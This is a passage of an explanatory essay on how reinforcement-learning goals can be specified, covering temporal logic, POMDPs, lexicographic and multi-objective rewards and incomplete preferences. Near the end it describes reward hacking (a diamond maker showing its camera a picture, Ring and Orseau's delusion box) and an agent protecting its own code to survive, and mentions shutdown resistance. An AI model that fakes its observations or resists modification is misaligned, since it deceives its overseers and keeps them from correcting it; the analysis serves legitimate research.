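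A discounted sum is an especially poor match for "infinitely often", because no finite part of a run affects whether the run satisfies it. Suppose one robot visits its charger at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, and another visits at each of the first hundred steps and then never again. Only the first robot satisfies G F charged. But with a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor of 0.95, the first robot scores about 4.0 and the second about 18.9.

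*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers usually train an agent to satisfy an LTL formula. They convert the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the run's progress towards satisfying the formula. They then add the automaton's state to the environment's state, attach rewards to the combined states and run a standard learning algorithm. This is state augmentation again, and it lets the rewards depend on whatever part of the run's history matters to the formula.

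Alur and colleagues show, however, that some LTL goals can't be translated into discounted rewards, even if the rewards may depend on a finite record of the past. They require the translation to leave the environment unchanged and to work for all transition probabilities, because a learner doesn't know these probabilities in advance.

Even "eventually" can cause this difficulty. Suppose an agent wants to get into a building and has two options. It can gamble, which gets it in with probability 0.9 and otherwise shuts it out for good. Or it can knock, and each knock has a probability p of getting it in. If p is above 0, however small, the agent should keep knocking, because it will eventually get in with probability 1. If p is exactly 0, it should gamble. The best policy therefore changes abruptly at p = 0.

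Discounted values can't change abruptly in this way, because a very small p makes almost no difference during the early steps, the only ones with significant weight. If the rewards make gambling better than endless knocking when p is 0, they also make it better when p is positive but small enough, so the agent gambles when it should knock. A designer who knows p can choose the rewards and the discount factor to suit it, but no single choice works for every p.

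Approximate translations don't work in general either. Alur and colleagues call a translation robust if policies that are nearly optimal for the rewards are also nearly optimal for the original goal. They prove that the goals of reaching a target and of never failing have no robust translation into discounted rewards, even if the designer may also modify the environment.

### What a learner can guarantee

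The same sensitivity to small probabilities makes LTL goals hard to learn by trial and error. Yang and colleagues consider two environments in which an agent should eventually reach a target. In the first, action 1 leads to the target with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. The second environment swaps the two actions. In both, the agent otherwise stays where it is. Repeating the right action reaches the target with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does. But until the agent has moved to the target or the dead end, it can only guess which action is right.

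The usual standard for a learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct". The algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of trials that may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment but not on its unknown probabilities. In the two environments, an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. For 90% confidence, this is 161 trials if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any number of trials chosen without knowing p is too few for some values of p.

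Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable to this standard only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the target within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the target" does not, because a run that has not yet reached the target may still do so. "Always stay safe" also fails to meet it, because a run that has been safe so far may later become unsafe. Alur and colleagues independently prove that goals of reaching a target or staying safe are not learnable in this sense.

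Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms for LTL goals. In the experiment with the two environments, the number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Discounted rewards are learnable to this standard because discounting gives little value to distant rewards, which is also why it distorts the goal. In Yang and colleagues' example, with p = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.95, the right action is worth only 0.019 because the agent usually takes hundreds of steps to reach the target. A learner that chooses the wrong action loses at most 0.019, so it counts as nearly optimal even though it will never reach the target.

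A designer can avoid the problem by setting a deadline or by giving the learner a lower limit on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also mention algorithms that report a guarantee of how close their policy is to optimal, though the guarantee may be uninformative. None of this affects an observer, because an observer isn't training anything.

### Goals with no best policy

Without discounting, a goal may have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem may open only one door, can listen without penalty and wants to maximise its chance of choosing the safe door. It can always raise that chance by waiting until reports of the tiger behind one door outnumber reports of it behind the other by a larger margin. But if it listens forever, it never opens a door and so never chooses the safe one. No policy is optimal, because for every policy there is a better one.

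Under McGregor and colleagues' definition, an observer therefore can't attribute this goal to any system, however carefully the system listens. They remark that every teleo-environment has an optimal deterministic policy, but they prove only that for every policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well. With a discount factor below 1, a POMDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy. In the tiger problem, discounting makes a later success worth less, and at some point another report is no longer worth the delay.

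Other goals have optimal policies, but none that a finite device can carry out. Suppose the tiger problem repeats forever, and the agent should open the safe door infinitely often and the tiger's door only finitely often. If it always waits for a lead of two, it opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time, and therefore infinitely often. Any other fixed lead also results in infinitely many errors. But the agent can wait for a lead of one in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Its chances of error are then 0.15, 0.03, 0.005 and so on, which add up to about 0.19, so with probability 1 it makes only finitely many errors.

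That policy requires the agent to count the rounds, and the count has no upper limit. The belief state isn't enough to follow the policy, because the agent returns to even odds at the start of each round but has to behave differently each time. The main convenience of a POMDP, that the best action depends only on the present belief, therefore doesn't extend to this goal. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give an example with the same structure and note that no strategy with finite memory achieves its goal.

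### Which questions a program can answer

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, 2003) showed that it is undecidable whether a POMDP with an infinite horizon has a policy whose value exceeds a given number. The result covers discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, and the probability of avoiding certain states. Belly and colleagues cite this work for the extreme case of an agent that receives no information and must reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

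Belly and colleagues ask instead whether some policy satisfies an LTL goal with probability 1. A program can always answer this question when the goal is to reach a target or to visit it infinitely often, but the question is undecidable when the goal is to visit the target only finitely often.

Some researchers look for POMDPs that are easier to analyse. Their method keeps a list of the states the agent might be in and ignores the probabilities. The tiger problem has only three such lists: left, right, and both. This makes the problem finite, but it can give the wrong answer, because an agent at even odds has the same list as an agent that is 99.9% sure.

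The wrong answers disappear if the agent learns the exact state often enough. Belly and colleagues define two conditions of this kind:

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, whatever the agent does, it will with probability 1 know the exact state infinitely often. The method then gives correct answers for visiting a target infinitely often or only finitely often. The question is still undecidable for goals that require one event infinitely often and another only finitely often.
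- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every change of state has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. The method then works for every LTL goal, although in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the POMDP.

They illustrate the second condition with a modified tiger problem, where listening gives a correct hint 80% of the time, a wrong hint 15% of the time and an unmistakable signal 5% of the time. The agent can now listen until it hears the unmistakable signal, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then open the safe door with certainty.

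Belly and colleagues report that their exact algorithm did better on this problem than three standard deep learning programs trained on rewards. This is weak evidence against rewards, because the programs trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings. The reward was also 100 for a good event and −1 for a bad one, which gave little incentive to avoid the tiger.

The method can also help with POMDPs that aren't revealing. One can modify the problem so that every step has a small chance of giving a signal that identifies the state, and then run the algorithm. If no policy achieves the goal with certainty even with this extra information, none does in the original problem. If some policy does, the original problem may or may not have one.

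### Optimal action that nobody can check

Biehl and Virgo require every output of a machine to be optimal for the POMDP that an observer ascribes to it. Madani, Hanks and Condon's result implies that no program can check this in every case. Suppose the ascribed POMDP offers a fixed reward for resting, and the machine always rests. The machine is optimal exactly when no other policy is worth more than resting forever. A program that could always check optimality could therefore decide whether a POMDP has a policy worth more than a given number, which is impossible.

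With discounting, this limitation is fairly mild. If no reward is larger than R in size, the rewards from step n onwards can't add up to more than γⁿR/(1 − γ), so a program can calculate the value of each action as precisely as required by planning far enough ahead. If the machine's action is better than all the others, or worse than one of them, the program will eventually detect the difference. It may run forever only if the machine's action is exactly tied for best. An observer who asked only whether the machine's actions were within about 1% of the best could always get an answer, which is another reason not to require exact optimality.

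For the goal of succeeding at least once, allowing a margin of error does not help in the same way. A program can show that a finite machine is not optimal by finding a plan with a higher probability of success. But if it finds no such plan, it can't in general establish that the machine is even close to optimal, because a longer plan might do much better. Discounting removes this difficulty by giving distant successes almost no value.

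Both definitions remain meaningful despite the undecidability. A given machine is either optimal for a given problem or not, even if nobody can find out, and for many particular POMDPs, including Sondik's, the answer is known. An observer who is free to ascribe any problem can also choose one whose solution is obvious, since every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The observer is more likely to be unable to tell whether the machine is optimal when there are independent reasons to ascribe a particular problem, such as knowing what the machine's designer built it to do.

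## Goals whose parts cannot be traded at a fixed rate

A reward is a single number, so a POMDP puts everything the agent cares about on one scale. If a delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute a delivery takes and 1,000,000 points for injuring someone, it will accept a one-in-a-million risk of an injury if doing so saves more than a minute. Some goals have no rate at which one part can be traded for another, and others have a rate that changes during the run.

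### Safety first, then speed

Suppose the robot should always take the safest route and use speed only to choose between equally safe ones. Such a goal is called lexicographic, because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words: the first difference decides. The robot has three routes:

| Route | Risk of an injury | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0 | 20 |
| Park | 0 | 30 |
| Main road | 0.001 | 10 |

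The canal should come first, the park second and the main road last. Any penalty above 20,000 points per injury produces this ranking, but even a penalty of 1,000,000 can give the wrong ranking when the robot mixes routes. If the robot takes the main road on one trip in 200 and the canal on the rest, its risk is 0.000005 and its average time is 19.95 minutes. A robot that puts safety first ranks this mixture below the park, which has no risk. With the penalty of 1,000,000, however, the mixture costs 5 + 19.95 = 24.95 points and the park costs 30, so the mixture ranks higher. The same reversal occurs with any larger penalty if the robot takes the main road rarely enough.

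The goal violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function over complete trajectories ranks these options correctly either. The axiom requires some mixture of the canal and the main road to be exactly as good as the park, but the canal alone is better and every mixture that includes the main road is worse.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that agents who satisfy the other three axioms still maximise expected utility, except that the utility may be a list of numbers in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition under which two numbers are enough. There must be one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other consideration, and preferences among the remaining outcomes must satisfy continuity. The first number is then the probability of safety minus 1. For a safe step e followed by a future τ, the two numbers are

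u₁(e · τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e · τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward of 10 therefore counts as 9 if the rest of the run has a 0.1 chance of disaster.

Much of the usual theory still holds. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with a visible state, some deterministic policy that depends only on the state is best from every starting point. This is not true of constrained goals, such as arriving as fast as possible while keeping the risk at or below 0.0005. With that goal, the robot does best by tossing a coin to choose between the canal and the main road, for an average trip of 15 minutes.

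The proof assumes that every component has a discount factor below 1. In the safety-first utility above, the first component's discount factor is exactly 1, so the theorem covers that goal only if the designer discounts safety too, which would make a late injury count for less than an early one.

Strict priority can also paralyse an agent that is uncertain about the state. In the tiger problem, an agent that puts avoiding the tiger before winning the prize never opens a door. Even when reports placing the tiger behind one door outnumber the others by ten, the tiger still has about a 3 in 100 million chance of being behind the other door, while listening has no risk. The lower-priority part of the goal matters only when two actions are exactly equally safe, which is rare for an agent that relies on noisy reports. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals whose parts can't be traded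 off may be uncommon in practice, and that a scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

An observer has less need for a lexicographic goal, because a robot that always takes the canal is optimal whether safety has absolute priority or an injury subtracts 10,001 points.

### Combining several rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider agents with several reward functions and a rule that turns the expected totals into a ranking of policies. They keep the states, transition probabilities and discount factor fixed, and ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking. Their answer is that the rule must amount to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic priority and three other natural rules:

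- maximise the smallest of the expected totals;
- bring as many of the totals as possible up to a minimum level;
- maximise one total while keeping another above a minimum level.

Maximising the smaller of two reward totals can express the goal of the clerk who should write the date in the same order on two forms. Suppose one reward is for writing M on form 1 and D on form 2, and the other is for D on form 1 and M on form 2. Each reward is 1 on form 1 and 1/γ on form 2, to make up for the delay. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the consistent policies DD and MM earn about 5.3 of each reward, while DM and MD earn about 10.5 of one and nothing of the other. The rule therefore ranks DD and MM above the mixed policies, and no single Markov reward over the two states can produce that ranking.

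However, a clerk who tosses a coin for every date also earns 5.3 of each reward on average, although its dates often don't match. The rule depends only on expected totals, so it can't distinguish this clerk from a consistent one.

Unlike lexicographic priority, the three rules in the list violate the independence axiom, so even a list of utilities in order of priority can't represent them. Under the first rule, for example, DM and MD are equally bad, but a coin toss between them is better than either.

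### Two people who discount differently

Imagine a household robot that serves two people with equal weight, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. A benefit that each of them values at 1 has a joint value of 0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ if it arrives after t steps. The cost of waiting one more step changes with t:

| Step t | Joint value of a benefit at step t | Joint discount for one further step |
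|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

No constant discount factor fits this table. If the robot can provide a benefit of 1 now or 1.25 at the next step, it should act now, because 1.25 × 0.70 is less than 1. If the same choice lies five steps ahead, it should plan to wait, because 1.25 × 0.88 is more than 1. But if it restarts the calculation at step five with the same weights, it will abandon that plan and act at once.

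Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can turn out. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, and play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
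| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each person's preferences and the joint preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and don't change over time, and that the joint preferences are indifferent whenever everyone is. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the joint value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Delaying a future by one step multiplies V₁ by γ₁ and V₂ by γ₂. A single discount γ can have the same effect only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, which is impossible if the two people discount differently and both weights are nonzero. The proof also covers discounts that vary with the state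 and action.

The sum of two discounted totals is still an ordinary utility function over trajectories, so expected utility can represent this goal even though Markov rewards cannot. Pitis makes Markov rewards work again by letting the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. This adds only one number per person to the state. In the example, a step of play is worth 0.5 at the start and a step of work is worth 0.3. One step later, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned.

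After ten steps, this repair gives the patient person about 360 times the weight of the other, though both may still be living in the household. In effect, the robot forever follows the preferences they had on the first day. Pitis considers this a strong objection to fixing long-term plans in this way, and proposes two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every N steps, or mix a small share of fresh weights into the old ones at each step.

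He tries the second compromise on an agent that gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. If the old weights never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the standards of the first step. If the old weights keep a share of 0.9 at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays at every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the same standards, only slightly less.

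### A total above a threshold

A fundraiser must raise at least 5 in total over two steps. On the first step, it receives 1 or 3 with equal probability. On the second, it can take 2 for certain or gamble, with a 0.4 chance of receiving 4 and a 0.6 chance of receiving nothing.

If it received 3, it should take the certain 2, which brings the total to 5. If it received 1, the certain 2 isn't enough, so it should gamble. This policy reaches the target with probability 0.7. Always taking the 2 succeeds with probability 0.5, and always gambling with probability 0.4. But an agent that maximises its expected total always takes the 2, because the gamble is worth only 1.6 on average.

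State augmentation solves this problem completely. If the state includes the running total, the designer can give a reward of 1 on the last step when the total is at least 5. The designer can also cap the recorded total at 5, so it needs only six values if the amounts are whole numbers.

The same repair works for an agent that is averse to risk because each extra unit of the total matters less to it than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can represent such an agent unless the state includes the running total. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one discounted total must be a straight-line function of the other. A reward therefore can't reproduce the logarithm of another reward's total, or any other standard formula for risk aversion. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including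 those that are impossible in a particular environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, the state already determines the total, so a designer can transform the total freely.

One kind of risk aversion needs no record if the discount may vary from step to step. Suppose the utility of an undiscounted total G is −e^(−αG), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If the first step brings r and the later steps bring G′, then

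−e^(−α(r + G′)) = e^(−αr) · (−e^(−αG′)).

The first reward multiplies the utility of everything that follows by a positive number. This never changes which future is best, so the agent can ignore the rewards it has already received.

### Acting unpredictably

A guard checks one of two doors every night, and nobody should be able to guess which. If the guard checks the left door with probability p, its expected utility for the night is

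p u(left) + (1 − p) u(right),

which is a straight line in p. If one door has a higher utility, the guard does best to check that door every night. If the utilities are equal, every value of p is equally good, including 0 and 1. No choice of utilities makes p = 0.5 better than all the alternatives.

Longer runs and more complicated utility functions don't make randomising better than every fixed plan. A guard that randomises each night is equivalent to one that randomly draws a complete plan for all nights at the start. The guard's expected utility is the average over the plans it might draw, so at least one fixed plan does as well as the random policy, even if the utility function covers hidden states and the whole history. Maximising expected utility therefore can't express the goal of being unpredictable for its own sake, whether or not the model is a POMDP. A guard with this goal violates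 the independence axiom because it is indifferent between the doors but prefers a coin toss to either.

The objective has to depend on the probabilities with which the guard checks each door. If a designer instead rewards sequences that look random, such as those in which each door comes up about half the time, a guard can earn the full reward by following a fixed list, and anyone who has seen the list can predict every check. At each step, regularised reinforcement learning adds to the reward a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. If that term is their entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and the doors are otherwise equal, the guard does best to check each door with probability 0.5. If checking the left door is worth 1 more and the entropy has a weight of 1, it does best to check the left door with probability 0.73.

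If the guard wants to be unpredictable only because burglars study its habits, its real goal is to catch burglars. The problem is then how to model the burglars, not how to state the goal.

An observer can describe a guard that tosses a coin to choose which door to check as optimal for rewards that value both doors equally. But a guard that always checks the left door is also optimal for those rewards, so they don't explain why the first guard tosses a coin.

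### Keeping the way back open

Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, such as the instruction that it should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. They call these goals modal because they concern what is possible. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot may enter a cellar. In one building the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. A penalty for entering the cellar is right only in the second building. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way as a modal one. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on the environment. They consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory, because the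 designer would have to work out every state from which the robot can return. Reinforcement learning is often used to avoid needing such knowledge.

A POMDP can go further, because its hidden states can include which building the robot is in. A penalty for entering the cellar in the second building is then an ordinary Markov reward, even if the robot doesn't know which building it has entered. But the designer has to list the possible buildings and decide where the robot can get trapped in each one.

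The definition also leaves open what "able" means for an agent with limited knowledge. If a keypad opens the cellar door from inside, some sequence of actions leads back to the start. A modal reward based on transition probabilities therefore counts the return as possible, even though a robot that doesn't know the code may be unable to get out.

### Seventeen ways to rank policies

Subramani and colleagues cover most of these goals in their comparison of 17 formalisms. The formalisms fall into ten groups according to what determines a policy's rank:

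| What determines a policy's rank | Formalisms |
|---|---|
| Expected rewards for single steps | Discounted Markov rewards; long-run average rewards |
| Expected rewards that depend on a finite record | Reward machines |
| The probability of satisfying a formula | Linear temporal logic |
| The expected value of a function of the run | Functions of trajectories; a transformed total; a combination of several totals |
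| A function of one expected total | Outer nonlinear Markov rewards |
| Rewards plus a term for the action probabilities | Regularised reinforcement learning |
| A number for the probabilities of all trajectories | Functions of those probabilities; functions of how often each transition occurs; a combination of several expected totals |
| An ordering of those probabilities | The same three, with an ordering in place of a number |
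| A number for the policy itself | Functions of policies |
| The policy's place on a list | Orderings of policies |

Subramani and colleagues prove that when a row contains three formalisms, all three can express the same rankings. Where several of the goals belong depends on whether the transformation comes before or after averaging. The fundraiser's threshold applies to the total it actually obtains, so the transformation comes before averaging, and a function of trajectories is enough. A threshold on the average total, or on the probability of some event, applies after averaging. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of trajectories can express the goal of making an event at least 50% likely while being indifferent to any higher probability. The unpredictable guard also needs a formalism that takes the probabilities into account. Safety first may need an ordering, because some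 lexicographic rankings can't be represented by giving each policy a single number.

The familiar formalisms are mostly not stronger or weaker than one another. Each of the following can express something that another can't:

- Linear temporal logic can separate a policy that never makes a mistake from one that makes a mistake with a tiny probability at every step, since the second will almost surely make one eventually. Under discounted rewards and reward machines, such a tiny change in the policy can change its value only slightly.
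- Discounted rewards can rank three fixed policies in strict order in an environment without chance. A formula of temporal logic can't, because each run simply satisfies it or doesn't.
- Discounted rewards can favour a policy that does better only in the first few steps. An average over the infinite future can't, because it gives those steps no weight.

Among the most expressive ways to define a goal, assigning a number to each policy can distinguish two policies that differ only in states neither reaches. Ranking probability distributions over trajectories can't, because both policies produce the same distribution. Only ranking the policies themselves can express every goal, and it requires specifying the full ranking directly.

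Some of the equalities in the table depend on unlimited freedom in choosing functions. A transformed total can express any function of the trajectory because the designer can choose rewards that give every trajectory a different total. With a discount factor of 0.1, for instance, the decimal digits of the total could record the whole run, and the transformation could decode them. Combining expected totals may require one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 functions for a grid of 100 cells with four moves. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that such constructions may have little practical significance.

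They also consider only policies without memory, and expect many of their results, but not all, to carry over to policies with memory.

Subramani and colleagues have general doubts about tractability, but they did not assess how expressiveness trades off against ease of optimisation. Skalse and Abate are more hopeful about several of these goals. They point to existing algorithms for lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive objectives, and outline a gradient method for any smooth combination of expected totals.

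### Whether one number is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward is enough to drive most of the behaviour found in natural and artificial intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), which Subramani and colleagues summarise as arguing that rewards with several components are necessary, especially for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, one concern of Vamplew and colleagues is that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

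The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors make a claim about what reward maximisation can produce, so they only need the behaviour to be optimal under some reward. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the delivery robot always takes the canal, which meets this standard. But in a fixed environment with a visible state, any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, so examples like this give their claim little support. Whether simple rewards lead to intelligent behaviour in rich environments is a separate, empirical question.

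Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case about what a designer should write down. A penalty that works for three known routes may fail when a new route offers a smaller risk, and it ranks some imperfect policies wrongly even on the original three. Still, the claim that several components are necessary is too strong for some goals, since the fundraiser and the household robot need only a single reward and a little more state.

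Extra reward components also achieve nothing if the designer adds them up with fixed weights. Even with a better rule for combining them, they may not be enough, as the example of the coin-tossing clerk shows. Subramani and colleagues cite a proof by Miura (2023) that rewards with several components, each required to reach a minimum level, can't express every set of acceptable policies.

### Values that cannot be ranked

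Every goal so far has ranked all the alternatives, even when it allowed no exchange rate between its parts. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some values may not be comparable at all. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may be impossible to rank against each other in the abstract. They also ask what common unit could measure the value of both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They argue that because the reward hypothesis requires complete preferences, rewards can express only goals without such incomparable or incommensurable values.

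Incomparable values violate the completeness axiom, but values without a common unit need not, since an agent can rank them without measuring them. Safety first, for example, gives a complete ranking without an exchange rate, and it violates continuity instead. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan are right that rewards exclude both kinds of value, but completeness alone excludes only incomparable values.

They also object that independence excludes some attitudes to risk, citing a paradox from the economist Maurice Allais. In the standard version, many people prefer a guaranteed one million dollars to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning one million has a utility of 1, the first preference implies that five million has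 a utility below 1.1 and the second implies that it is above 1.1, so no utility function for money fits both. The paradox is a problem for expected utility in general, but it doesn't affect the simpler kind of risk aversion that a running total can handle.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose giving up rewards.

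### Incomplete preferences and money pumps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference, indifference and a preferential gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, an extra dollar with the egg will make them prefer the egg. If they have a preferential gap, the dollar may change nothing. A defender of rewards could reply that they still have to choose, and that their choice reveals a ranking, but an arbitrary choice doesn't mean that the two have equal value to them.

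In discussions of AI safety, researchers have often claimed that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way and better off in none. Thornley argues that this doesn't follow from any theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete preferences.

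There is an argument for completeness from money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. It may swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

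Thornley replies to the money pump that the agent does not have to make the second swap. It can follow a rule never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses A⁻ and keeps the album. He proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. The rule requires memory, because whether the agent may accept A⁻ depends on whether it once had A. In a POMDP, the state would need to record the options turned down.

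One objection in the forum discussion is that a trader can still exploit preferential gaps by swapping goods in whatever direction completes a cycle, since the agent has no preference against any single swap. But the agent can refuse a trade even if it has no objection to it, and Thornley's rule blocks the last step of the cycle. Another objection is that completeness seems reasonable, and nobody has described a capable and useful system that would do well without it. One suggested use of preferential gaps is an agent with no preference between being shut down early and running for longer. With complete preferences, a slight improvement to the longer run would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, but a preferential gap could remain after such changes.

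John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in the post *Why Subagents?*. He imagined an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, yet nobody can exploit it. It behaves like a committee whose members must all approve a trade. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew the claim and wrote that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

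A two-member committee that never accepts a loss to one member for a gain to the other can do worse, on average, by both members' standards. Suppose it will be offered one of two trades tomorrow, with equal probability. The first gives one member 10 and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. The committee would refuse either trade, so neither member would gain anything. If the members instead agree today to accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain 4.5.

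After making this agreement, the committee acts like an agent that adds up its members' utilities. The agreement gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to adopt an exchange rate for trades it can foresee. It doesn't determine the rate, because any weights between 1:10 and 10:1 would lead the committee to accept both trades. It also doesn't undermine Thornley's narrower claim that the cited theorems don't establish completeness.

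An observer would have trouble detecting a preferential gap. An agent that follows Thornley's rule and ends up with the album behaves just like one that prefers the album. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see the agent choose again after one of the prizes has changed. If it once takes the egg over the album, and another time takes the album over the egg plus a dollar, no utility function over the prizes fits both choices. Even then, an observer who is free to choose the hidden states can add a state for the agent's changing taste and describe each choice as optimal for its taste at the time.

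## Goals about things the agent never observes

An agent whose job is to make diamonds can either work, which produces a diamond with probability 0.9, or hold a picture of a diamond up to its camera. If the reward is 1 when the camera shows a diamond, the expected reward is 1 for holding up the picture and 0.9 for working, so the agent does best to hold up the picture. If the reward is instead 1 when a diamond exists, the expected reward for working is still 0.9, but for holding up the picture it is 0.

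A POMDP allows the second kind of reward because R depends on hidden states. The agent doesn't mistake the picture for a diamond, because its belief update accounts for its own actions. It could still be fooled if someone else held up the picture and its model left out that possibility. The agent also doesn't need to see the diamond. With the camera switched off, working is still worth 0.9 under the reward on hidden states, but 0 under the reward on observations.

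Besides hidden states and observations, a utility function can depend on the agent's actions or on its own internal states. Each choice gives a different diamond maker:

| Utility depends on | What the agent values | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | A diamond exists | Works |
| Observations | The camera shows a diamond | Holds up the picture |
| Actions | Going through the motions of working | Works, even if the machine is broken |
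| Internal states | Being convinced that there is a diamond | Works, unless it can tamper with its own beliefs |

A utility function can also depend on environment states, actions and internal states together. For example, a person might care about others' welfare, refuse to lie and want to feel happy.

A POMDP's reward depends on environment states and actions, and a designer can include observations by adding the latest one to the state. How to handle goals about the agent's internal states is less obvious. The expected reward for a diamond equals the probability the agent assigns to there being one, so an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants to be convinced of them make the same choices as long as their beliefs update correctly. They differ if a pill can make them believe in a diamond that isn't there. The agent that wants to be convinced takes the pill, while the agent that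 wants diamonds judges by its current beliefs that the pill won't make any.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a general version of the picture. Its delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d. If the environment produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o).

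Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and maximises expected reward. It isn't computable, but is useful for studying what an extremely capable agent would do.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and it would earn an average of r̄ per step without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

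p > 1/(2 − r̄).

This threshold is about 0.91 for a diamond maker that earns 0.9 by working and 0.67 for one that earns 0.5, so an agent that is worse at its job needs less evidence before it cheats.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that don't maximise a reward signal. The first wants to reach a goal once, and recognises success only by its observations. Success loses half its value with each step of delay, so if the box can display success in one step and real success takes five, the agent uses the box once it thinks there is at least a 1/16 chance that the box exists. The second wants to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to produce an easy sequence. The third wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids using the box constantly, because the box would only show it what it had programmed. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments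 rather than full proofs.

The outside world can still matter to an agent that uses the box. Ring and Orseau also consider a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box guarantees the highest reward as long as the agent's code stays intact, so the agent only needs to protect its code.

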